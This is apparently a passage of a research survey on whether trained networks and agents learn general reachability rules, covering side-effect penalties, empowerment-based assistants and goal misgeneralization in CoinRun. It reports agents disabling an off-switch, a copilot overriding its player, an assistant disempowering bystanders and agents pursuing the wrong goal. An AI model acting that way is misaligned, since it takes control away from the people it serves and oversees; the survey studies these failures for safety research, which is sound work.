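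Training may also favor simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, as many training methods already do, is a very strong prior for functions with short programs. If so, the calculation with twelve maps would be closer to what happens in a network than it might seem, though its constants would still be unknown.

But the bias depends on the network's design. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by changing how they set the initial random weights, which made the networks behave more chaotically and generalize worse. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses work that traces the bias to ReLU, a standard component that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Networks that use ReLU are close to ideal for classifying images but do less well on data in tables. A network's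 design therefore affects which functions count as simple, just as the choice of programming language affects which functions have short programs, and a designer can't assume that reachability will count as simple.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* also points to a gap in the theory. Classical learning theory measures the simplicity of a whole class of models, and has proofs that simpler classes generalize better. Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, but nobody has a comparable proof for that. Networks may generalize well for some reason other than their tendency to be simple.

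Most of this research is about networks that learn to match inputs with outputs. An agent's inputs are its observations and its outputs are actions, so any preference for simplicity applies to its policy. The evidence therefore supports the calculation that includes the planner, and has little bearing on utility functions on their own.

### From simple policies to learned goals

Researchers disagree about whether arguments like these can predict what a trained system will want. Those who think they can argue that a capable system has to act well in far more situations than it could memorize. A planner with a compact goal is then much shorter than a collection of habits (1,200 bits compared with 9,600 for twelve maps), so they expect training to find something like it. In one exchange about utility theory, a researcher took the more moderate view that it is better to think of an agent as learning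 a map and using it to improve a policy than to assume either a simple policy or a simple goal.

The other researcher in the exchange objected that utility functions are a misleading way to think about goals. Rules such as "never lie" are hard to express as utilities, and people also have goals about their own goals. Precision alone doesn't make a prediction about an agent's goals more reliable, and he compared utility theory to behaviourism in psychology, which was more precise than everyday ideas about the mind but less accurate.

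Turner objects to the step from selection to goals. A reward selects for everything that accompanies it in training, so one needs to explain how particular computations formed and which of them the reward strengthened. Unlike selection alone, a simplicity argument at least offers a way to choose among the things that accompany the reward. But it favors the shortest description in a language we don't know. With 11 or 12 maps, an error of 10 bits would be enough to reverse the prediction. The prediction is much safer with 50 maps, because the gap between tables and rule is then over 600 bits.

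Much of the disagreement depends on whether training produces a planner with a goal that could be changed separately from the rest of the network. If it does, the length of the goal matters, and the general rule has a good chance of being learned when the training maps are varied enough. If the network is instead a large collection of habits, no utility function usefully describes it, and its behaviour in a new map depends on which habits apply.

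Experiments can narrow this down. The three situations in the table above distinguish all four translations, but in all three, an agent that only checks whether it can leave a lamp would behave exactly like one with the map-dependent goal. Telling these two apart requires the map with the closet. If the pit also has a ladder, the general rule favours P, while the shorter rule scores both lamps equally.

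## What networks learn when trained to judge reachability

The map with the closet would test what an agent does. In a more direct experiment, without an agent, researchers train a network to answer questions about which places connect, then test it on questions unlike those in training. The network is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The environment is represented as a graph, in which nodes are states and links are possible moves. In some experiments, every question is about the same graph, so the network can store the answers in its weights, as in a fixed table. In others, each question comes with a new graph, so the network needs a rule that works on any graph.

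### One graph, stored in the weights

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a single graph. Each training example consists of a start node, a target node, and then a route between them. The network learns to predict the next node and is then tested on producing routes between new pairs of start and target nodes.

A simplified one-layer transformer scores each possible next node by adding two learned numbers. The first is high if the training routes contain a link from the current node to that node. The second is high if that node came somewhere after the start on a training route to the same target. Wang and colleagues prove that training keeps lowering these numbers for combinations that never occur in the data, provided the current node or the target occurs in other examples.

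Suppose such a network trains on two routes from map 1, one from L to A and one from A to S, and then has to find a route from L to S. Node A has a high link score from L, but its target score is low because it appears in a training route to S only as the starting node. Node S has a high target score, so the network may output S as the next node even though there is no link from L to S. Adding the route L, A, S to the training data would raise A's target score and fix the problem.

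Full transformers with up to six layers had the same weakness on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. They were usually much less accurate on pairs that could be connected only by joining pieces of several training routes. Wang and colleagues inspected the weights of one-layer networks and found that reachable pairs that no training route had shown looked almost the same as unreachable ones. They attribute this to the training objective, because a network that predicts the next node does best by matching the frequencies in its data, so giving weight to a correct but unseen route increases its training error.

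Letting the network try its own routes might fix this. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning is better at finding paths than imitating examples, mainly because of exploration. A network that explores could find the route L, A, S without anyone adding it to the data.

The experiment closest to a fixed table is in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025). The network is given only the names of two nodes and must predict whether one can reach the other. It is trained on most of the pairs in one graph and tested on the rest.

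Accuracy was close to 100 percent on two-dimensional grids where every link goes up or to the right. In such a grid, one node can reach another if and only if neither of the destination's coordinates is lower. For a grid of 100 nodes, 200 coordinates therefore determine reachability for all 9,900 ordered pairs. Roy and Saparov think the networks learned something like these coordinates. Their evidence is that accuracy fell when the grid had more dimensions or when the graph consisted of many separate chains.

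With ten separate chains, accuracy was about 60 percent for 50 nodes in total and 80 percent for 100, but close to 100 percent for 200 or more. Larger networks didn't help. Longer chains probably helped because they provide more examples. Ten chains of five nodes contain 100 connected pairs, while ten chains of 80 contain 31,600.

So a network can fill in missing entries of a table that is regular enough, but the result is still a fixed table in compressed form. If somebody locked a door in the grid, the coordinates would still produce the old answers, just as the table for map 1 does in map 2.

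### A new graph in every example

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a new graph each time, with up to 41 nodes. The input listed the graph's one-way links, followed by a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next node on a route to the goal. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", roughly how many steps ahead the network must search to choose the right node.

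The training data made a large difference. Long lookaheads are very rare in ordinary random graphs, and a network trained on such graphs did poorly on long lookaheads even when its training included some. Saparov and colleagues constructed graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple clues did not help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on every kind of test graph.

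To find out how the network worked, the researchers altered its internal connections and the node names in the input, one at a time, and recorded which changes affected the answer. The network keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph. At each layer, it merges sets that overlap. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, the merged set shows that node 1 can reach node 5. The reach of a set can double at every layer, much as in the method that covered a corridor of 1,000 rooms in ten rounds. This merging explained almost all the answers of the trained networks, but not those of an untrained one.

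This is a general rule, but it worked only over a limited range. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but failed beyond that, although six layers that each double the reach could in principle cover 64 steps. Saparov and colleagues found that the network often merged smaller sets than it could have. Training did not penalize this, because a lookahead of 12 requires fewer than six layers.

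Training also failed more often as the graphs grew. The share of random starting weights from which an eight-layer network learned the task fell towards zero, and on graphs of 31 nodes larger networks were no more reliable. Training can therefore fail to find a general rule that fits all the data, even when the network is able to implement it. The comparison of bit counts for twelve maps did not account for this.

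### When a shortcut beats the rule

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes with two-way links to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connected them. The transformers nearly always got every pair right on new random graphs of the same kind. They almost never did on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate clusters of ten fully linked nodes, and adding layers didn't solve the problem.

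To explain this, Ye and colleagues worked out how long a route a network of fixed depth can detect. In their simplified transformer, the input shows which nodes are one link apart. Each layer can join three known routes end to end, so one layer covers routes of up to 3 links, two layers cover 9, and L layers cover 3ᴸ. They prove that any such network with nonnegative weights fails on some graph where two connected nodes are 3ᴸ + 1 links apart. In experiments without the restriction on weights, two-layer networks were reliable up to 9 links and three-layer networks up to 27. The corridor of 1,000 rooms would need seven layers.

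The ends of a ten-node chain are 9 links apart, so a two-layer network could have solved the two chains. The problem came from longer routes in the training data. If two nodes in a training graph are 12 links apart, the right answer is "connected", but a two-layer network can't establish this by joining routes. It can still reduce its error by scoring two nodes as connected whenever both have many links. This shortcut works well in random graphs, because well-linked nodes mostly belong to the same large connected part. In the two clusters, every node is well linked, so the shortcut also scores the 100 pairs whose nodes are in different clusters as connected.

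Ye and colleagues show that the simplified network's weights split into a part that joins routes and a part that counts links. Disconnected graphs weaken the counting part, because it produces false connections. Connected graphs whose routes are too long strengthen it. The balance between these two kinds of graph determines what the network finally learns.

An ordinary two-layer transformer solved the two chains and did better on the two clusters when all graphs with a shortest route of more than 9 links were removed from its training data. A one-layer network, which can cover 3 links, did best when its training included routes of 3 links but none longer. When the longest training routes had 2 links, it didn't learn to handle 3. Including a small share of graphs with longer routes did no harm.

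Like the rule "can the agent leave?" in the trap grids, counting links usually gives the right answer in training without checking for a route. Using fewer graphs removed this shortcut, but adding more random graphs of the same kind would not have. Description length alone would not have predicted this result, because the description lengths of the two rules stayed the same throughout, while the general rule's ability to fit the training data with the available layers changed.

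### More steps instead of more layers

A network can also search further by reusing the same layers. In chain-of-thought reasoning, it outputs each step as text, which becomes input for the next step. In latent reasoning, it feeds its internal state back in without converting it to text.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, compared five versions of the same four-layer transformer. Each problem listed one-way links and asked which of two candidates was reachable from a given node. They trained all five versions on 400,000 problems with routes of 3 to 6 links. One version answered directly, one had six blank pauses before answering, and one learned to write out the shortest route. The other two had six latent steps and were trained without example routes.

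On new problems with 3 to 6 links, every version except the direct one was highly accurate. On routes of 7 to 12 links, the latent versions did best and the chain-of-thought version did worst, even though it was the only one shown the steps during training.

Cheng and Zhang traced these failures to shortcuts by editing graphs to change one clue without changing the answer. In the training graphs, the right candidate tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this pattern, the direct and pause versions made many more mistakes. The change barely affected the chain-of-thought version, but that version depended on how many links went in and out of the nodes next to the start.

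This is probably because its training routes contain no wrong turns, so it has to choose the correct first node before exploring anything. Saparov and colleagues point out that avoiding a wrong turn can require doing the whole search before writing the first step. They also trained networks to write out searches with dead ends and backtracking. These networks needed only a constant number of layers but still struggled on larger graphs.

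A latent state can represent several routes at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can solve this kind of problem on any graph up to a chosen size, if it takes more latent steps than the graph's diameter (the length of the longest shortest route between any two nodes). After C steps, its state is a mixture of all the nodes reachable from the start within C moves. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

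Other researchers had found similar mixtures in networks whose answers didn't depend on them, so Cheng and Zhang tested directly whether their networks' answers did. They ran a latent network on two graphs that differed in one pair of swapped links and had opposite answers, then moved the internal state from one run into the other at a chosen step. This often switched the answer in the version that could see only its latent states when answering. If the swapped links were far from the start, moving the state switched the answer only at later steps, as one would expect from a search that spreads outward.

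Eight of that network's 20 components were enough to reproduce its choice in 90.9 percent of the longer problems. Without those eight, the figure was 52.7 percent, close to chance. The network solves problems with up to twelve links in six steps, so it can cover more than one link per step. It does about as well with five or seven steps.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports a stricter relation for another network that reuses its layers. The network needed at least N steps to judge a route of N moves, and with one step fewer its accuracy dropped to chance. Adding steps restored accuracy only up to a point, after which the network also had to be wider.

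Extra depth doesn't help if the failure comes from the range of the training data. *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) describes fixed-depth networks that learned to estimate distances of up to 5 links. At a distance of 8 links, their estimates were off by about 3, which the researchers attribute to the training range rather than a lack of layers. A recurrent network, which reuses its layers, stayed accurate.

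Networks that write out their steps can also generalize with suitable training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on short problems involving 12-node chains, with rewards only for its final answers, went on to solve longer problems. But this task is easier than Cheng and Zhang's because chains don't branch.

| Network | Longest training problems | Longest it solved | Where it failed |
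|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, Saparov and colleagues | 12 steps | 14 steps | 15 steps |
| Reused layers, *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* | 5 moves | 8 moves | 10 moves |
| Recurrent network, *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* | 5 links | 8 links | Test ended at 8 |
| Written steps, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* | 4 steps | 11 steps | Test ended at 11 |

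*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about the training graphs, a transformer that repeats one block of layers can generalize from short paths to much longer ones. This proof and the table suggest that reusing layers makes a network more likely to learn a general rule. In practice, though, a rule that extends from 5 moves to 8 is far from one that works on any map.

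### Large language models

Large language models were trained on far more varied text than these small networks, and they can reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested several models, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, on graphs described in the prompt. Accuracy fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew, and it fell sooner when the graph had more branches. Limits on answer length didn't explain the drop.

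Newer tests show how much reasoning helps on simple chains. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gave models lists of equivalences and asked what followed from them. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was reliable over only one link. The reasoning model R1 had an error rate below 1 percent that rose slowly with chain length, since each added link is another chance for error.

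*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested whether eight more recent models could tell if one real scientific paper was connected to another through citations in either direction. Most prompts were about 200,000 tokens (word pieces) long and contained a lot of irrelevant text. When the route contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time, which was no better than guessing.

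A second experiment suggests that these models stopped searching too early. In a multiple-choice version with one reachable paper, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68 percent. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was never correct, Luna's score fell to 14 percent and it produced about half as much reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97 percent. Asking for more reasoning effort didn't reliably improve accuracy.

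Counting the reachable papers was harder still. It is the same calculation as counting reachable states, one measure of option value, and a single missed branch makes the answer wrong. Four of the eight models never gave a correct count. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 79 percent for groups of 100 papers to 25 percent for groups of 250. These figures are rough because each setting had at most 100 examples. A short program can compute the right answers from the same links, so a model that can run code can easily avoid the problem.

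If an agent relied on a model that tended to answer "no", the model might classify both lamps as having no way back. Both would then score 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the lamp it could leave.

### Judging a route back and valuing it

Most of these experiments don't test whether a network can judge if an agent can return to its start, which is the question that matters in the two-lamp world. In the graphs of Ye and colleagues, all links go both ways, so an agent can always retrace its steps. The graphs of Saparov and colleagues and Cheng and Zhang contain no cycles, so an agent can never return to a node it has left. A network could do well on either kind without seeing a map where some places are traps and others aren't. A better test would mix one-way and two-way links and have the network judge whether the agent can return to its start.

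Even a network that passed this test would only be judging reachability, not valuing it. Suppose two agents in map 1 use the same perfect judge of whether they can get back to S. One has the original two-lamp objective, so it goes to L. The other gains 1 for being stuck instead of losing 1, so it goes into the pit. A third agent might get its reward from a fixed table and not use the judge at all. The judge's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict which lamp an agent will choose.

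## How agents trained to keep options open behave in new environments

Researchers have trained several kinds of agent to keep options open, but they have usually tested them in the environments where they trained. Finding out what an agent prefers requires changing the map after training and watching what it does. Many of the existing experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and use small grids or simple games. The agent typically gets a reward for a task, plus a bonus or penalty that depends on what it could still do.

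### Lost reachability in small grids

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent at each step

task reward − β · (1/n) Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0),

where s is the state the agent has just entered, b is a baseline state, and the sum runs over all n states y. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. With the start as the baseline and no discounting, an agent that enters the pit in map 1 pays 0.75β, because it can no longer reach three of the four states. Going to L costs nothing.

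The agent uses its own moves to learn which states can be reached from which others. It begins by assuming that no state leads to any other. Whenever it moves from one state to another, it records that every state leading to the first also leads to every state reachable from the second. The researchers trained it for 10,000 episodes in each grid and scored it in the same grid.

The choice of baseline had a large effect. In one grid, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent interfered by taking the dish off the belt. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, and reachability was discounted, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. It did this because the vase would have broken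 without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. A baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action avoided both problems. In the grid with the box, the agent chose the safer sideways push under all three baselines with the average loss, but under none of them with the yes-or-no test.

The agent can add routes to its table but never delete them, a weakness that these experiments couldn't reveal. If the agent fills in its table in map 1, moves to map 2 and tries the ladder, it adds a route from P to S. But it keeps the old route from L, so it receives no penalty at either lamp, although the penalty at L should now be 0.75β. The formula depends on the map, but once the agent has explored the training grid, its estimate works like a fixed table.

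In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward with ten randomly drawn future tasks at a time. They compared an exact calculation with a small neural network that estimates the value of any goal state from any current state. In the grids where the exact calculation was feasible, it prevented all side effects, and with a do-nothing baseline the agent also left the sushi alone. A reward for being able to return to the starting state saved a vase in the agent's way, but had no effect when the task required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin that then disappears. The agent had already lost that reward, so it pushed boxes against walls to save time.

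The network was less reliable:

| Side effects per episode | No extra reward | Future-task reward, network |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the last grid, so only the network could handle it. But the network takes only the current state and the goal as inputs. These don't identify the map, so the network would give L the same value in both maps until further training corrected it.

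*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) comes closer to a real later test because the future tasks actually arrive. A robot gets ten tasks in a row and plans each one using an estimate of how much work the later ones will take. In one example, the robot has to clear a block out of its way. A short-sighted planner puts the block in the blue region, then has to move it again when the next task needs that region. The anticipating planner does slightly more work at first to put the block where it won't interfere. A bad estimate here creates real extra work, which isn't guaranteed when the future tasks are only simulated.

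### Penalizing any change in what the agent could achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with arbitrary goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the value under goal i of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The agent's reward is

task reward − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, wait),

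where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The method is known as attainable utility preservation.

Suppose the agent in the two-lamp world can also wait at S and in the corridor, and the only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step spent at S. With γ = 0.9, waiting at S is worth 10, and jumping into the pit in map 1 is worth only the 1 for the current step. Leaving out λ and the denominator, the penalties are:

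| Move | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From S into the pit | 9 | 0.9 |
| From S into the corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| From the corridor to L | 0.81 | 8.1 |

With the right Q-values, the agent receives a small penalty for moves it can undo and a large one for moves it can't. But an agent that learned its Q-values in map 1 and kept them would use the first column in map 2. It would receive a penalty of 9 for entering a pit it could climb out of, and a total penalty of 1.71 for walking to a lamp where the door locks behind it.

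Turner and colleagues had the agent learn the Q-values by trial and error in each grid, over 6,000 episodes. They normally used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals, but five were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. This suggests that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving its ability to achieve a few goals also preserves its ability to achieve many others.

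The penalty applies to gains in options as well as losses, to discourage agents from disabling their off-switches. In one grid, the episode ends early unless the agent disables a switch within two steps. An agent penalized only for losing options disables the switch, because staying on doesn't reduce its options. Under the full method, the agent left the switch alone only when it could simulate several steps ahead with a perfect model. Without the model, the penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, the penalty for disabling the switch is then 1 at γ = 0.996, when it should be 250.

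The full method passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. The 2018 reachability penalty failed two, but they expect it would pass all five with the same baseline and a penalty for gains.

### New levels in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved the method to SafeLife, a game in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building gray cells in marked areas. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignores.

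A SafeLife level has billions of states, so the agent can't store a value for each. The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learns to compress the screens it sees to a single number. This number is the only auxiliary goal. Another network learns the Q-values for that goal over a million steps. That second network then stays frozen while the agent trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty, which this time has no denominator.

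Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty:

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green cells | Higher | 28 percent of the unpenalized agent's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75 percent |
| Build cells, more green cells | Lower | 63 percent |
| Build cells, with new cells appearing at random | 11 percent higher | 39 percent |

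In these runs, the researchers trained and evaluated the agent on the same eight levels. They also varied the number of levels, and one version used a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even the method's worst setting caused fewer than the agent without a penalty. With the single-number goal, the task reward fell as the number of levels grew. When the network compressed each screen to 16 numbers instead of one, the agent could avoid side effects without losing reward, even with a new level every episode.

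The version with new levels is the best evidence among these experiments that a learned estimate of option value can carry over, because the frozen network's estimates still helped on levels that weren't in its training. However, all the levels are different states of one large world, since the agent can see the walls and crates around it and the rules for moving them are always the same. A single function of the state could therefore be right for every level, just as one table could cover both two-lamp maps if the state included the ladder and the lock. Testing a new map in the strict sense would mean changing the rules, for example by making the crates too heavy to move.

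The penalized agent also learned some tasks faster than the unpenalized one. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may work partly like potential shaping, as a hint about the task. The reduction in side effects therefore doesn't show that the agent acquired the goal of keeping options open.

### Assistants that empower a person

An assistant can also try to preserve someone else's options. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

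task reward + c · empowerment of the person.

In one grid experiment, blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but didn't know the person's goal. It estimated the person's options by sampling 1,000 possible futures from the current layout and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. When blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, this assistant always freed them, and they reached their goal in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that instead guessed the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also always succeeded, and took 2.57 steps. When the goal-guessing assistant treated every cell as a possible goal, it succeeded half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal.

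Du and colleagues also tested a copilot for Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so they simulated ten random futures from each state and used the variance of the final positions instead. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time when the copilot's reward included the empowerment bonus, and 17 percent when it didn't. The weight c was only 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the lander's options open but stopped the player from using them.

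One part of this study did change the environment, by changing the pilot. Du and colleagues treat the pilot's actions as part of the transition function. They trained copilots with several simulated pilots and tested every copilot with every pilot. A pilot who pressed a wrong button 30 percent of the time landed 11.6 percent of attempts alone, 8.5 percent with the best copilot trained without the bonus, and 30.7 percent with the best copilot trained with it. Because they report only the best copilot for each pilot, the figures don't show how much worse a copilot does with a pilot it hasn't trained with.

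The bonus comes from simulations that start in the current state, so it depends on the environment being simulated. The trained copilot is a network that chooses an action based on the lander's state and the player's recent inputs, without running any simulations. If gravity in the game changed, the bonus would adjust at once, but the copilot would need more training.

Myers and colleagues removed the need for simulations. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant with the reward

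(φ(s, assistant's action, person's action) − φ′(s, assistant's action)) · ψ(g).

Here φ, φ′ and ψ are lists of numbers that networks compute, and g is a later state. The networks learn from the pair's past experience, so that the result estimates, up to a constant, the logarithm of

(probability of g given the person's action) / (probability of g without knowing that action).

If g has probability 0.8 after the person's action and 0.4 on average, the reward is log 2, or 1 bit. The assistant is therefore rewarded when the person's actions affect what happens later.

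With two blocks in the grid, this assistant did about as well as the one based on random futures. With more blocks it did much better, and the older method fell below an assistant that acted at random. In a cooking game with a simulated cook, it also had the highest scores:

| Kitchen | New method | Random futures | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
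| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

This reward measures effective empowerment, the control the person actually exerts. Someone who always does the same thing in each state has an effective empowerment of zero, because their action adds no information once the state is known. A door they never use adds nothing to effective empowerment either, so the assistant is rewarded for something narrower than keeping options open. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also warns that empowerment can conflict with what people want, as when a couple choose to have a child and give up many possible holidays.

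| Source of the option-value estimate | What changed after training | Nearest translation |
|---|---|---|
| Routes the agent has found (2018) | Nothing | Fixed table, once exploration ends |
| Network for future tasks (2020) | Nothing | Fixed table in compressed form |
| Learned Q-values in grids | Nothing | Fixed table, with a model of the map in some versions |
| Frozen network in SafeLife | Layout, in one experiment | Fixed function of a state that includes the layout |
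| Simulated futures | The pilot, in one experiment | Map-dependent |
| Networks trained on the pair's experience | No change of rules reported | Fixed table, updated during training |

### Language models and bystanders

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the same estimate to agents that act through text. A language model first turns each observation and action into numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state. In small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

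These experiments measure empowerment but don't use it as a reward. Song and colleagues found that agents with higher empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks, and they propose it as a measure of capability that doesn't require anyone to specify goals. But an agent can score highly because it is good at reaching its goals, even if its goal is to enter a room and never leave, so the score can't replace a test of whether the agent values being able to go back.

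A different problem arises when several people share an environment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in grids with movable boxes. At each step, the assistant's reward is the user's effective empowerment,

I(the user's next H actions; the state after H steps),

which they estimate by sampling futures. They then compare the bystander's discounted total of the same quantity with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. If the total is lower, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

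The assistant harmed a bystander in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate changed greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. These percentages don't measure whether an assistant trained in one grid behaves the same way in another.

Their theorem gives a condition for such harm. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If the assistant's discounted count of trade-offs exceeds the reference assistant's by at least η, the bystander loses at least ηδ from them. The bystander ends up worse off if its gains from everything else are smaller than ηδ. With η = 5, δ = 0.2 bits and other gains of at most 0.6 bits, the net loss is at least 0.4 bits. The proof only adds up the losses and gains,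 so the hard part in practice is measuring them.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues argue that measures of reachability can miss this kind of harm. For example, if an assistant opens a door on its own schedule, pressing the door button no longer has any effect. A bystander can still reach the same rooms but has less control over when.

### The coin at the end of the level

In all these experiments, bad behaviour in a new environment could come from a lack of skill or from a wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues separated the two using CoinRun, a video game where the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still moved skilfully through the new levels, but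 they often passed the coin and ran to the end.

The reward was always for reaching the coin. But in training, reaching the coin also meant reaching the end of the level, so pursuing either one earned the same reward. Training on more such levels doesn't help. *CoinRun* (2023) trained its standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and still treats the result as a case of an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Adding more trap grids of the same kind wouldn't have favoured the general rule either.

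Training on more varied levels does help. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, and agents missed it less often as the share of those levels grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that limited variation could be enough, since agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. The equivalent in the two-lamp world would be to include the map with the closet in training.

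*CoinRun* also tests a fix for agents whose training levels all have the coin at the end. Its algorithm keeps learning, without reward, on levels where the coin is elsewhere, and the paper reports that the agent then pursues the coin. This requires access to the new levels before the agent's behaviour on them matters. That could be a problem for an option-value agent outside a simulator, because if it explores map 2 by walking to L, it gets locked in on its first attempt.

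The CoinRun results show that a trained agent can keep its skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. However, collecting a coin is a reach objective, and the test moves the coin to a new visible position without changing the rules, so the results leave open which translation of an option-value objective an agent would carry over.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an option-value reward with its translations into utility functions. In SafeLife, for example, the agents with and without a penalty were meant to behave differently from the start. A matched comparison would use rewards that have the same best policy in training, so that any difference on a new map comes from the way the objective was written.

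The obvious version of this experiment would train one agent in map 1 on the original score and another there on the fixed table, but it can't work. The two rewards are equal for every ending in map 1, so if the agents start with the same weights and make the same random choices, they receive the same rewards throughout and end up identical. Using fifty training maps, each with its own table, wouldn't change this, because an agent that gets only numbers can't tell whether a search or a lookup produced them.

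The original and the fixed table can differ in their effects only if the agent still uses its reward after training. Even then, the difference follows from the formulas and needs no experiment. For agents that keep only their trained network, the open questions are how much the variety of training maps matters, and whether a later test or policy-copying leads to different behaviour from the original score. An experiment could answer them as follows:

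1. Generate many worlds like the two-lamp world, some of them with closets, and show the agent every ladder and lock so that it can tell the maps apart.
2. Train separate groups of agents on the original score, a later test and policy-copying, with the same network, worlds and number of steps. Let every episode continue through the request to return, but pay only the later-test group for answering it. Pay all rewards at the end of the episode, so that no group gets earlier feedback than another.
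3. Calculate the best policies exactly, to confirm that all three rewards favour the same moves before the request.
4. Repeat the training with 1, 2, 12 and 50 worlds.
5. Freeze the networks and test them in new worlds, with the buttons swapped, and after telling the agents that no request will come.
6. If an agent chooses a lamp it can't return from, check whether its network contains the information that there is no way back. If it does, the agent has a different goal. If it doesn't, the agent may only lack the skill to judge.

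Each group needs many separately trained agents, because repeated runs of one network mostly produce the same choice. If 20 agents chose between the lamps at random, 15 or more would pick the right one about 2 percent of the time.

The closest precedents are the SafeLife runs with new levels, for option value, and the CoinRun runs with varied coin positions, for design. If CoinRun is a good guide, the variety of the training worlds will probably matter more than the choice among the three rewards. The most likely exception is the later-test group when its agents know that no request will come.
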